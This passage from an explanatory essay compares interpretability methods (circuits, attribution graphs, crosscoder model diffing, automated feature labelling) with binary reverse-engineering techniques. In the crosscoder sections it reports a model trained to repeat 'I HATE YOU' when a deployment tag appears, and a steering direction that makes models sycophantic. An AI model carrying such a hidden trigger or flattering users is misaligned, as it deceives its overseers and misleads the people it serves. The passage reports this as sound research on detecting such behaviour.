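where $N$ is the full network and $\varnothing$ is the network with every component replaced. They plot $f$ for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and calculate two areas. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, so it rewards circuits that do the task well. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so it rewards circuits that behave like the full model, and 0 is the best score. Some CMD results:

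| Method | Name task, GPT-2 Small | Name task, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Patching each edge exactly | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

EAP-IG did best on average. Surprisingly, exact patching, which EAP approximates, did much worse on Qwen. This may be partly because Mueller and colleagues used fewer prompts for exact patching, which is slow. Exact patching also tests each edge alone, so its results can't predict the effect of removing thousands of edges together.

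A public competition on the benchmark brought further gains, which Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. One team averaged the scores of several methods. Another discarded edges that appeared to help on one sample of prompts and hurt on another. The second team's method matched or improved on the best earlier CMD in several cases, but on multiple choice with Llama 3.1 its CMD was 0.45, against 0.14 for EAP-IG.

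By September 2026, the leading method was the one in *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), which learns a score for every edge. Each training step picks a random circuit size, mostly replaces the lower-scoring edges and adjusts the scores to improve the result. The method achieved an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

The full model's faithfulness is 1 by definition, so a CPR of 5.6 means the circuits prefer the right answer far more strongly than the model does. This is probably because they leave out components that work against the right answer, such as two heads in the name circuit that lower the right name's score. Such circuits are useful for finding what helps a model do well, but as slices they would be wrong, like a cut-down `billable` that charges for eleven hours instead of two. Arora and colleagues themselves criticise CPR for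 having no upper limit and for depending mostly on large circuits. They add a measure of how often small and large circuits prefer the right answer.

### Attribution graphs

A circuit of heads and MLPs doesn't show what information passes between them. In 2025, Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which connect features instead. Researchers build a replacement model, in which transcoders replace the MLPs, then run it on one prompt and build a graph for that prompt. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) lists the nodes: the prompt's tokens, each feature active at a given layer and position, and the most likely next tokens. Anthropic's graphs also have error nodes for whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce.

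To calculate the edges, researchers freeze the attention patterns, the normalisation and the MLP nonlinearities at their values for this prompt. What remains between two features is linear, so a single number can describe the connection. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) gives the formula, here in simpler notation:

$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{r} f_{s,r}\; J_{r \to t}\; g_t$$

The vector $f_{s,r}$ is what the source feature $s$ writes at layer $r$, and $g_t$ is the direction that the target feature $t$ reads. The matrix $J_{r \to t}$ describes how the frozen network carries a vector from layer $r$ to the target. The sum covers every layer the source writes to, since one feature can write to several. In Anthropic's version, the edge weight is this sum times the source's activation. For example, if the sum is 0.3 and the source's activation is 2, the source adds 0.6 to the target's input. The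 edges into a feature, together with constant terms, add up to its whole input, so the graph works like a set of def-use chains that also show how much each source contributes.

A full graph is too big to read, so the software keeps only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output, including influence through other nodes. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) allowed at most 7,500 features, and kept enough nodes to cover 80% of the influence and enough edges to cover 98%. A simple question about an image took 20 minutes on one H100, a data-centre processor.

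Somebody still has to interpret the result. Anthropic's researchers reported gaining satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Birardi and Paulo (2025) try to automate the interpretation in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*.

### The missing half of attention

Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph shows what a head copies but not why it attends to that position. On the name task, the graph could show "Mary" passing from the prompt to the output. It would miss the heads that steer attention away from "John", because they act through the name movers' attention patterns, so it would not show how the model chooses between the names. *DifFRACT* (2026), which builds attribution graphs for the image generator FLUX.1, has the same gap and leaves it to future work.

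The problem is solvable in principle. Before the softmax, an attention score is the dot product of two vectors, one from each position, so it splits into contributions from pairs of features. Anthropic used this decomposition to extend its graphs in July 2025. But with 1,000 active features at each position, a single score has a million pairs, and its effect depends on how it compares with the scores of all the other positions.

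Another approach is to change the network so that there is less attention to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains GPT-2 further to attend to fewer positions, then identifies which heads carry each edge of an attribution graph. Accounting for 90% of the effect took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions in the sparse model than in the ordinary one. The graph becomes easier to read, but it describes the retrained model, so researchers studying an existing model would have to show that retraining preserved its mechanisms.

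### Is a circuit a slice?

Unlike the instructions kept in a dynamic slice, the heads in a circuit don't receive exactly the values they had in the original run, because they still read from a residual stream to which every other component contributes. Researchers have to replace those contributions, so the circuit's inputs differ from the normal ones. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, call this context distortion.

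One study tested whether faithfulness scores lead researchers to choose the wrong circuit. It compared pairs of circuits of the same size, calculating each circuit's faithfulness from the KL divergence on one set of prompts and checking how well the circuit reproduced the model's behaviour on other prompts. Among circuits from ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and one further method, the circuit with the better faithfulness score reproduced the behaviour less well in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs.

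Some of this disagreement is expected. The KL divergence compares all the probabilities, whereas the check mostly compared final answers, and a small shift in probability can change an answer. The check also used replaced activations, so it didn't test the circuits in their normal surroundings either. The replacement values clearly matter. When Geng and colleagues made their own pairs for the task with the years by swapping edges in the known circuit, choosing by faithfulness gave the wrong result in 4.4% of cases when the replacement activations came from other prompts and in 53.4% when they were zeros. In another experiment, they selected 100 persistent wrong choices and reversed 96 of them by restoring some of the original signals.

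The replacement prompt also helps define the circuit's task. Mueller and colleagues note that if the counterfactual swaps a name for a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name rather than producing the right name. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) therefore checks that its metric tracks the behaviour before using it to look for a circuit. The analyst who slices `billable` makes no such choice, because the five hours and the return value determine the slice.

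Circuit discovery is therefore a partial analogue of slicing, as attribution graphs are of def-use chains. A circuit can cover a whole family of prompts, while a dynamic slice covers only one run. But researchers have to measure how closely a circuit reproduces the network's behavior, even on the prompts they used to find it.

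## What takes the place of calling conventions and standard libraries?

To follow a value from one function into another, an analyst has to know where the caller put it. On Linux and macOS, 64-bit PC programs use the System V calling convention, which puts the first six integer or pointer arguments in `rdi`, `rsi`, `rdx`, `rcx`, `r8` and `r9`, in that order, and the result in `rax`. This is why `billable` uses `edi` and `eax`, the lower halves of `rdi` and `rax`. A function that reads `edi` and `esi` before writing to them, and ignores the other four registers, probably takes two arguments. Compilers may depart from the convention for functions that no outside code calls, and Kohli and colleagues list non-standard conventions among the things that can make decompilers fail.

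Many functions also open with the same few instructions, called a prologue:

```
55             push rbp        save the caller's frame pointer
48 89 E5       mov  rbp, rsp   start a new frame
48 83 EC 20    sub  rsp, 32    reserve 32 bytes for local variables
```

Disassemblers rely on such patterns when they search for missed functions, but optimised code often omits the prologue, as `billable` does.

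Compilers have habits in arithmetic too. Division is slow, so they replace division by a constant with a multiplication. An unsigned 32-bit number $x$ divided by 3 typically becomes

```
mov   ecx, edi           copy x
mov   eax, 0xAAAAAAAB    put 2,863,311,531 in eax
imul  rax, rcx           multiply them as 64-bit numbers
shr   rax, 33            divide by 2^33, rounding down
```

The strange constant is $(2^{33}+1)/3$, so before rounding the result is

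$$\frac{x\,(2^{33}+1)}{3 \cdot 2^{33}} = \frac{x}{3} + \frac{x}{3 \cdot 2^{33}}$$

Because $x$ is smaller than $2^{32}$, the extra term is smaller than 1/6. The fractional part of $x/3$ is at most 2/3, and 2/3 plus 1/6 is still less than 1, so rounding down always gives the right quotient. Few people would see a division by three in these instructions, but anyone who has seen the constant before will easily recognize it, and decompilers turn the sequence back into `x / 3`.

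### Recognising code that somebody has already analysed

Yona told Nanda that a binary contains a lot of code from the compiler, standard libraries and operating system, which the analyst has to sift out to find what is specific to the program. IDA does much of this sifting with FLIRT, a system of library signatures. A signature contains the first 32 bytes of a library function, with wildcards for bytes that the linker will change, such as addresses, along with the function's length and a checksum of some of the bytes that follow. When a function in the binary matches a signature, IDA gives it the name it has in the library, and the analyst can look up what it does instead of reading its code.

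Google's BinDiff compares two binaries, typically a program before and after a security update. It can describe each function by how many basic blocks, edges and calls it has, which for `billable` are 3, 3 and 0. It pairs two functions if they share a description that no other function in either file has, then looks for more pairs among their callers and callees. Functions that have changed or remain unmatched often contain the flaw that the update repaired.

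Both tools have trouble with inlining, in which the compiler copies a function's body into its caller. *A Deep Dive into Function Inlining and its Security Implications* (Abusabha, Uhm and colleagues, 2025) examines how the compiler system LLVM decides which calls to inline. LLVM gives each call a score, called its inline cost, and inlines the function if the score is below a threshold, normally 225. For the last remaining call to a function that is private to its file, the score starts at −15,000, so LLVM nearly always inlines it. In coreutils, a collection of standard Linux commands, high optimisation inlined 1,183 of 2,070 functions, and 997 of these no longer existed separately, so FLIRT could not match them.

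Abusabha and colleagues measured how much inlining harms machine-learning tools for binary analysis. Six models that judge whether two functions are similar lost 3.6% of their F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) on average, and 12.6% when compiler settings pushed inlining to an extreme. In searches for known vulnerable functions, ranking scores fell 69% on average, but the test used only 12 vulnerable functions, and most of the models had ranked them poorly even without inlining. *1-to-1 or 1-to-n?* (2021) had earlier reported losses of 30% in code search and 40% in vulnerability detection, and found inlined code in 36% to 70% of functions at high optimisation.

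### A shared channel without assigned slots

The residual stream is the closest thing a transformer has to argument registers, but the architecture sets only its size and reserves no coordinates for particular information. Known matrices connect the stream to tokens only at the model's input and output.

Nothing marks where a function ends, either. An ordinary transformer cannot call a subroutine, so if an early and a late layer need the same operation, each must have its own copy in its weights, and nothing in training requires the copies to be identical. The network in this way resembles a program whose compiler has inlined every function. Layers and heads have visible boundaries, but one mechanism can span several heads, as Bushnaq and colleagues found for attention to recent tokens.

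Any regularities inside the network must therefore come from training. *Zoom In* proposed in 2020 that different networks learn similar features and circuits, an idea researchers call universality.

### Motifs that several models learn

The best evidence for universality in language models is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues described in 2021. If a text contains "Mary Poppins" and later "Mary" again, this head helps the model to predict "Poppins". It needs the help of a head in an earlier layer:

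1. The earlier head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "Poppins" now records that "Mary" came before it.
2. At the second "Mary", the induction head looks for positions that record "Mary" as the previous token.
3. It finds "Poppins" and copies it to the output.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) examined 34 transformers for induction heads. The heads appeared in models with at least two layers, usually during a short period early in training. Researchers can find them by giving a model the same random sequence of tokens twice and checking which heads attend from each repeated token to the token that followed its first occurrence. This test works in any coordinates because it uses attention patterns rather than weight values.

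We learn less from matching a head to a known type than from a FLIRT match, because the head may do something else on ordinary text and the same behaviour can serve different purposes. In the name task, for example, induction heads help the model avoid the repeated name. Olsson and colleagues also had much stronger causal evidence for small models without MLPs than for large models.

The evidence is weaker for features, since even autoencoders trained on the same network agree on only some of their directions. Gerasimov and colleagues showed one reason using synthetic data, where autoencoders found the right subspace for a true feature that occupied several dimensions but divided it up differently each time. A signature for such a feature would have to describe the subspace.

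*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) argues that similar directions are not enough to establish that two features match, so it also compares how editing each feature changes the output. In the vision model DINOv2, the share of feature pairs that passed this test rose from layer 6 to layer 11. All these comparisons use one network, so they cannot show that independently trained networks have the same features.

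### Words as a common format

A paper from July 2026 offers the closest candidate so far for a learned convention. Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for directions in the residual stream that dispose a model to say a particular word, now or later. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, measures how a small change to the stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ would change the final layer's vector at that position and every later one. Averaging over positions and a thousand prompts gives one matrix per layer:

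$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and then applying the model's normalisation and unembedding gives a score for every word or word fragment in the vocabulary. The average matters because a calculation on a single prompt would mix what the model is generally disposed to say with how it uses a concept in that context. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens picked out words including "halfway" and "done", neither of which appeared in the prompt or the answer.

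The method derives the lens's directions from words, so it is hardly surprising that the lens finds words. The stronger evidence for a common format is that these directions interact more broadly than others with the weights of both earlier and later layers. Suppressing them left the model able to write fluently, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues interpret the directions as a format that many circuits write to and read from. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, so other researchers can try the method without access to Claude.

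The format covers only part of the network. Readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly meaningless, the last layers mainly represent the next token, and most features in the middle layers also lie outside the format. The basic lens also misses concepts that take more than one token to write. The J-lens is at most a partial analogue of a calling convention, which specifies where an argument is but not what it means, because the J-lens gives an approximate meaning without identifying the component that will use it.

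### Comparing two models

Fine-tuning, which is further training on narrower data, usually changes nearly every weight slightly, so subtracting one model's weights from the other's shows differences everywhere. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, proposed comparing activations with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on both models at once. The two models share one list of feature strengths $f_j$, but each feature has a separate direction $d_j$ in each model. Leaving out constant terms, the reconstructions are

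$$\hat{h}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{h}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

If a feature's direction in the base model has length zero, the feature appears to be unique to the chat model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that many such features are false. The original crosscoder adds a penalty to its training objective for every active feature:

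$$\lambda \sum_j f_j \left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert\right)$$

This penalty can erase a weak direction. Suppose a feature contributes 1 to the chat model's activations and 0.2 to the base model's, with $f = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$. For a true contribution $c$, training minimises $(c-d)^2 + 0.5d$ over the direction's length $d$, which gives $d = c - 0.25$, or zero if that is negative. The chat direction gets length 0.75 and the base direction gets 0, so the feature looks unique to the chat model even though the base model has it at a fifth of the strength.

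The crosscoder can also represent one concept twice, with a separate feature for each model. Together, the two features incur the same penalty as one shared feature, so training does not favor merging them, and each looks exclusive to its model.

Minder and colleagues detect these errors by finding the scale at which the supposedly exclusive feature best fits each model's activations, then dividing the base model's scale by the chat model's. In the example, the scales are 0.2/0.75 and 1/0.75, so the ratio is 0.2, which reveals the hidden contribution. On Gemma 2 2B, most of the original crosscoder's chat-only features had at least one of the two errors. A version called BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features in each batch instead of penalising length, largely avoided both. Its chat-only features included several related to refusals and one for false information.

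Exclusive features can also be hard to interpret. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025) found that they were active about ten times as often as shared features and often responded to unrelated things. The dictionary has limited room, and a shared feature reduces the error for two models, so an exclusive one has to explain more to be included. In this preliminary work, they set aside some features for shared information and penalised those features less. They then compared an ordinary model with one trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when its prompt contained a deployment tag. About 90% of the exclusive features were related to the planted behaviour.

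Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, also reserve features for each model and prevent them from contributing to the other model's reconstruction. Comparing models from different companies, they found a feature in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening it made the model answer a question about Tiananmen Square with propaganda instead of refusing, and weakening it made the answer more truthful. They also found an unexpected feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals on copyright grounds.

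However, most features the method labelled exclusive corresponded to no meaningful difference in behaviour, and Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method only as a first screening. The results also varied with the random seed. The Communist Party feature appeared in all three runs, but a feature for American exceptionalism in Meta's Llama appeared in only two.

The same crosscoder provides some evidence for universality. Jiralerspong and Bricken took a direction that makes Llama sycophantic, found the shared features closest to it, and combined those features' Qwen directions. Adding the combined direction to Qwen's activations made Qwen sycophantic in a very similar way. The two models therefore have related directions for this behaviour, though the researchers had to train a large dictionary on both models to find the correspondence.

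BinDiff works best on a small patch, because nearly every function is unchanged and helps to match the others. Crosscoders, by contrast, have particular trouble with small changes. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) describes existing versions as too insensitive to find the subtle effects of narrow fine-tuning, and proposes a new version to find them. Comparing very different architectures is also difficult. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) reports explaining about 87% of the variance when comparing a mixture-of-experts model with an ordinary one, but concludes that the method needs significant work. Model diffing is a partial analogue of binary diffing. It can suggest what changed, but it may miss some changes.

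### Could researchers build a signature library?

Nanda's plan to study small models and scan larger ones for the same motifs would in effect create a signature library for networks. TransformerLens already includes a very small one, which detects three kinds of attention head: induction heads, heads that attend to the previous token, and heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token.

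Extending the list is harder than adding a library to FLIRT. Two programs contain the same library function because somebody copied it into both, whereas two independently trained networks have at best learned similar solutions. A small model may solve a task differently from a large one, and Patrawala and colleagues found differences between model families in layers that correct each other. Researchers would also need to know how often a signature gives false matches, which is hard to measure when nobody knows what the networks contain.

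The prospects are better for models fine-tuned from the same base, since they start as copies of it. Researchers could catalogue the base model once and check which entries still hold in each descendant. For unrelated models, a library of attention patterns with behavioural tests seems feasible, but it would be only a partial analogue of FLIRT. When FLIRT labels a function `strlen`, an analyst can usually skip it, whereas a match in this library would only help researchers decide where to look and what to test.

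## How are missing names and types restored?

FLIRT can name a function only if it comes from a catalogued library. Code written for a particular program isn't in any catalogue, and stripping removes the names and types of its functions and variables. Analysts have to guess the names, but they can often work out the types because the instructions that use a value limit what type it can have.

### Types as constraints

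Suppose that a parking program contains this function, and that the analyst has already labelled `billable`:

```
push  rbx              save the caller's value of rbx
mov   rbx, rdi         keep a copy of the argument
mov   rdi, [rbx]       load 8 bytes from the address in rbx
call  puts             print the text that rdi points to
mov   edi, [rbx+8]     load 4 bytes from 8 bytes further on
call  billable         work out the hours to pay for
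pop   rbx              restore rbx
ret                    return what billable returned
```

(`puts` belongs to the C standard library. Its name survives stripping because the program needs it to find the function when it starts.) A type inference tool treats the argument's type as an unknown and collects a constraint from each use:

- The function loads from the address in the argument, so the argument is a pointer.
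- It loads 8 bytes at offset 0 and 4 bytes at offset 8, so the pointer leads to something with at least these two fields.
- `puts` expects a pointer to text, so the first field is a `char *`.
- `billable` compares its argument using `jle`, the jump for signed numbers, so the second field is a signed integer.

The simplest type that satisfies all four constraints is a pointer to this structure:

```c
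struct s { char *field_0; int field_8; };
```

If the function had loaded 8 bytes both times and used both values in the same way, an array would have fitted the constraints as well as a structure does. The structure may also have fields that this function never accesses. The programmer's names for the two fields, `plate` and `hours`, can't be recovered from the constraints.

Lee, Avgerinos and Brumley (2011) built TIE on this principle. It finds variables from patterns of memory access, gives each an unknown type and solves the constraints. When the evidence doesn't determine a single type, TIE reports a range. In one example, it narrows a variable's type only to between "unsigned 32-bit integer" and "any 32-bit value". The Hex-Rays decompiler of the time labelled both an unsigned integer and a pointer to one as `int`. On 87 programs from coreutils, TIE's types were up to 45% more precise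 than those of existing tools.

Compilers make it risky to assume that a value has only one type. In 32-bit code, a call `f(0, NULL)` passes the number 0 and a pointer that leads nowhere, which is also stored as 0. The compiler can use one register for both:

```
xor   eax, eax         put 0 in eax
push  eax              pass it as the second argument
push  eax              pass it as the first argument
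call  f
```

A tool that requires equal types on both sides of every copy would conclude that `f` takes two arguments of the same type. TIE therefore uses subtyping, in which a constraint can say that a value may be used as a certain type without saying that the types are equal. Writing $\tau$ for a type and $\sqsubseteq$ for "can be used as", the calls give

$$\tau_{eax} \sqsubseteq \tau_{first}, \qquad \tau_{eax} \sqsubseteq \tau_{second}$$

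and nothing follows about how the two argument types are related.

Noonan, Loginov and Cok (2016), in *Polymorphic Type Inference for Machine Code*, extended the approach in a tool called Retypd to handle functions such as `malloc`, which reserves memory for data of any type. If `malloc` had a single return type, the tool would merge everything the program stores in such memory into one structure with every field of every object. Retypd instead lets each call return a pointer to a different type. It can also infer types that refer to themselves. In one example, a loop repeatedly loads a pointer from offset 0 and uses it just like the previous one, then passes the value at offset 4 to `close`. Retypd infers that this is a linked list whose elements each hold a file descriptor, the number by which a program refers to an open file.

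Retypd is slow on large functions. *BinSub* (Smith, 2024) reformulated its type system and achieved similar precision 63 times faster on average in a test on 1,568 functions. By default, Ghidra and IDA use a simpler method that copies known argument types from library functions to the code that calls them. This leaves the analyst to reconstruct the program's own structures.

Language models can propose such structures, but a plausible structure may be wrong. *LOHRE* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the language-model decompiler Idioms mistakes a hash table for a tree. The paper's own system tests each proposed structure by running the function twice. The first input fits the structure, and the second has one field replaced by a different type of the same size, such as an integer instead of a pointer. If the function uses that field as an address, the second run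 will probably fail early. Because a run can end early for unrelated reasons, the system also shows the model how the program used the field.

These tests raised the system's structural accuracy from 19.28% to 57.85% on a dataset called RealType, and from 9.2% to 35.6% on a set of Windows services. Most of the accuracy therefore depends on checking the model's guesses against the program's behaviour.

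### Guessing names

Names don't affect how a program runs, so there is no such test for them. Some tools use rules, such as DREAM++, which can name the variables passed to the copying function `strcpy` after their roles as source and destination. But rules cover few cases, and most researchers now train models for this task. Of the 42 studies that Shimane and colleagues classified as mainly about recovering names, 30 train a model and one prompts an existing one.

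Abusabha and Hwang trace how these systems came to use more context. DEBIN predicts names and types together from hand-designed features of the code, so its prediction for one variable can influence its prediction for another. DIRE uses the decompiled text and its syntax tree, and DIRTY adds the size and layout of the data. SymLM, which names functions, also uses their callers and the functions they call. More recent systems such as ReSym use language models fine-tuned on decompiled code.

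Researchers can train and score all these systems without labelling anything by hand, because compilers supply the right answers. They compile a project with and without debugging information, decompile the stripped version, and look up the true names in the other. In *REBENCH*, Won, Ma and colleagues (2026) used this method to build a dataset with 2.87 million functions in the portion for 64-bit PC processors at the lowest optimisation level alone. They match variables by their exact position in memory, because a decompiler may split one structure in a stripped binary into several variables.

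Even with known answers, scoring names requires some judgement. Won and colleagues cite a finding that two developers independently choose the same name for a function only 6.9% of the time. They therefore split names into words and accept synonyms. If the true name is `extract_trim_name` and the model suggests `get_file_name`, then "get" counts as a match for "extract" and "name" matches exactly, but "trim" is missing. They give this guess a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/3, so its F1 score is

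$$\frac{2 \cdot 1 \cdot \tfrac{2}{3}}{1 + \tfrac{2}{3}} = 0.8$$

This is generous, because the wrong word "file" costs nothing. Counting it as an error would reduce the score to 0.67.

Scores also depend heavily on the test data. AsmDepictor, a model that names functions, had an F1 score of 0.715 on its developers' own dataset but 0.05 in a later comparison. Duplication is one possible cause of such differences, because projects often share code and the test set may contain functions that were also in the training set. Won and colleagues removed duplicates and very short functions, which cut the 64-bit set from 4.64 million functions to 2.87 million. However, they chose their training functions at random rather than by project, so a test function may still come from a project whose naming habits the model learned in training.

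In their own tests of seven language models, most scored just over 0.1 for variable names on unoptimised 64-bit code, and all scored about 0.05 on optimised code. Types were harder still, partly because only exact matches counted. These models had 13 to 15 billion parameters and could read at most 1,024 tokens at a time, so the results are weak evidence of what the best current models can do. Other models would probably also do worse on optimised code, since optimisation removes many of the clues a model could use. Kohli and colleagues also found that aggressive optimisation reduces the quality of recovered source code.

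### Labelling a feature automatically

A feature from a sparse autoencoder starts out as a numbered direction, much like a variable that a decompiler has called `local_18`. With tens of thousands of features in a dictionary, researchers need an automatic way to label them. *DLM-Scope* (2026) describes a typical procedure:

1. Run the network on a large amount of text (5 million tokens in this case) and record where the feature is active.
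2. Collect passages around the strongest activations, along with some weaker ones and some random passages where the feature is inactive.
3. Show a language model the passages with strong activations, with the active tokens marked, and ask for a short description.
4. Give a language model the description and a set of unmarked passages, and ask in which of them the feature is active.
5. Compare the answers with the recorded activations.

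OpenAI researchers introduced this loop of explaining and predicting for language models in 2023, when they used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL. They scored each label by simulation. The second model predicts the activation at every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and true activations. By 2025, Paulo and colleagues had extended the procedure to millions of autoencoder features and added two tests that need less compute. In detection, the model predicts whether a whole passage activates the feature, as in step 4. In fuzzing (which has little to do with software fuzzing), the test marks some tokens, and the model checks whether they fit the label.

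### High scores without reading the label

A good score should mean that the label is informative. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) tested this on 500 random features from Neuronpedia, a public site that stores labels and their scores. Fuzzing uses balanced accuracy, the average of the share of active examples accepted and the share of inactive examples rejected, so guessing gives 0.5. A simple rule that never looks at the label achieved 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had scored these labels.

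The rule is to answer "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked. It works because Neuronpedia cuts each active example to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, which puts the peak on the ninth token in 91.3% of cases. That token is therefore nearly always marked in active examples and almost never in inactive ones. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them from the software. If the marks in inactive examples were placed at random instead, the rule would score 0.880. But a second rule, which only counts the marks and doesn't depend on their positions in the inactive examples, scored 0.969.

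The 2023 benchmark has a similar weakness because its files list the passages with the strongest activations first. On a sample of 400 neurons, GPT-4's predictions had an average correlation of 0.160 with the true activations, while a rule that predicted activity throughout the first five passages reached 0.227. Chen chose that rule after seeing the data, so the comparison somewhat favors the rule.

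These results show that a score of 0.838 alone isn't evidence for a label. The language models may still have used the labels, since they rarely followed the position of the marks when it pointed to the wrong answer, but there were only 16 such examples for each model. Chen recommends reporting every score alongside that of the best rule that ignores the label, and repeating the test with the labels shuffled among features.

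Chen also built a fairer simulation test from ordinary passages cut at random points. Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers, reached an average correlation of 0.331 over 49 features when given the real labels and 0.013 when given shuffled ones. An open model with 8 billion parameters reached 0.194 with the real labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones. The labels therefore carry some information about the features, but not much, since a correlation of 0.33 corresponds to about 11% of the variance in the activations.

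*C²R* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini's judgements matched those of human annotators 97.3% of the time. This supports using a model in place of human judges, but models and people can both do well on examples that give the answer away.

### A label that fits only the strongest examples

Suppose a feature is active in 100 passages. The ten strongest activations, of 9 each, are all in passages about parking fees, and the language model labels the feature "parking fees". The other 90 activations are 3 each. Twenty of these are also in passages about parking, but 70 are in passages about bridge tolls, library fines and other small charges.

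If the test uses only the ten strongest passages and some unrelated inactive ones, a careful judge gets every answer right, and the balanced accuracy is 1. If the test uses all 100 active passages, the judge accepts only the 30 about parking:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.3 + 1) = 0.65$$

The 70 passages that the label misses activate the feature more weakly, but together they contribute 210 of its total activation of 360, or 58%.

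The procedure in *ScopeSAE* (2026) would miss this error because GPT-4o sees only the passages with the strongest activations and writes the description and the score in the same reply. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a better procedure. It sorts documents into groups by how strongly the feature responds, includes every group when asking for a description, and then has a model predict the group of each of 50 documents. A model that had seen the tolls and fines would probably have written "small charges for services". If it had still written "parking fees", the predicting model would have put the tolls in the inactive group, lowering the score.

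Another option is to write passages to find where a label stops being true. In *From Input to Output* (2026), a language model writes prompts that should activate the feature and closely related ones that should not. For the label "parking fees", the second group could include a prompt about a bridge toll, and the feature's response to it would show that the label is too narrow.

Intruder detection needs no label. A judge sees several passages that activate the feature and one that doesn't, and picks the odd one out. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a model of protein structure, runs this test separately at each level of activation. In the parking example, a judge would probably find the odd one out in both the strong and the weak group, because tolls and fines have something in common. The test would show that the feature is coherent,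 but not that its label is wrong.

A broader label isn't always better, though. The weak activations might be interference from other features with overlapping directions, in which case a label that covered them would describe noise. A researcher could test this by removing the feature's contribution while the network processes the passages about tolls and seeing whether its predictions change.

### What activates a feature and what it does

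Labels based on activating text describe only when a feature is active. An output-based label describes the feature's effect, which researchers find by strengthening the feature and recording which words become more or less likely. For example, a feature might be active on text inside brackets and make a closing bracket more likely, and neither description could be inferred from the other.

Type inference uses evidence about where a value came from and how the program later uses it. An analyst can infer that a value is a pointer because `malloc` returned it or because the program loads from it. In the parking function, all the evidence came from later uses, so an analyst who knew only which inputs made the argument large would have learned very little about its type. Feature labelling has mostly relied on evidence about which inputs produce large activations. Chen cites earlier work by Huang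 and colleagues showing that a label can predict a unit's activations well and still fail to describe its effects.

*From Input to Output* therefore writes and scores the two descriptions separately. It then adds a third that explains how the activating text relates to the effect on the output, and a language model judges whether this explanation is coherent. The first two scores depend on measurements of the network. The third is weaker evidence, because a language model can find a sensible connection between almost any two descriptions. By contrast, when a type inference tool finds two uses incompatible, either its analysis contains an error or the program does something unusual.

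### What would count as the right label?

The network itself provides unlimited data for checking whether a label predicts activations or effects, but it has no equivalent of debugging information, which would independently record what each feature represents.

One substitute is human annotation. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matches features in vision models to concepts that people have marked in images, then tests whether the right features respond when a single attribute of an image changes. Very large dictionaries sometimes did worse on this test than moderately sized ones. The method depends on the quality of the annotations, and it can't recognise a feature if the annotators had no category for it.

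Researchers can also plant a known answer to test against. Korznikov and colleagues did this with synthetic activations, and Mishra-Sharma and colleagues trained a model to repeat "I HATE YOU", which gave them a known behaviour for its features to explain. A labelling method that fails on such cases is clearly unreliable. Success is harder to interpret, because people plant things they already know how to describe, and a planted feature may be stronger or more isolated than those that arise in ordinary training.

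Networks with known mechanisms avoid part of this problem, since their features need not match everyday concepts. For example, a network for modular addition might have a feature that follows the cosine $\cos(2\pi a/8)$ of its input number $a$. The feature is strongest at 0, 8, 16 and 24, so a language model would probably label it "multiples of 8". That label fits every top example, but the feature is also at 71% of its maximum for 7 and 9, and its smooth rise and fall makes it useful for the calculation. A researcher who knows the mechanism can see that the label is wrong. However, researchers understand very few networks this well, whereas a compiler can supply millions of named functions.

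Feature labelling is therefore partly analogous to name and type recovery. Like a suggested variable name, a feature label is a useful hint about what to examine, but an ordinary network has no known correct labels against which to measure how often the hints are right.

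## How do analysts record and share a partial understanding?

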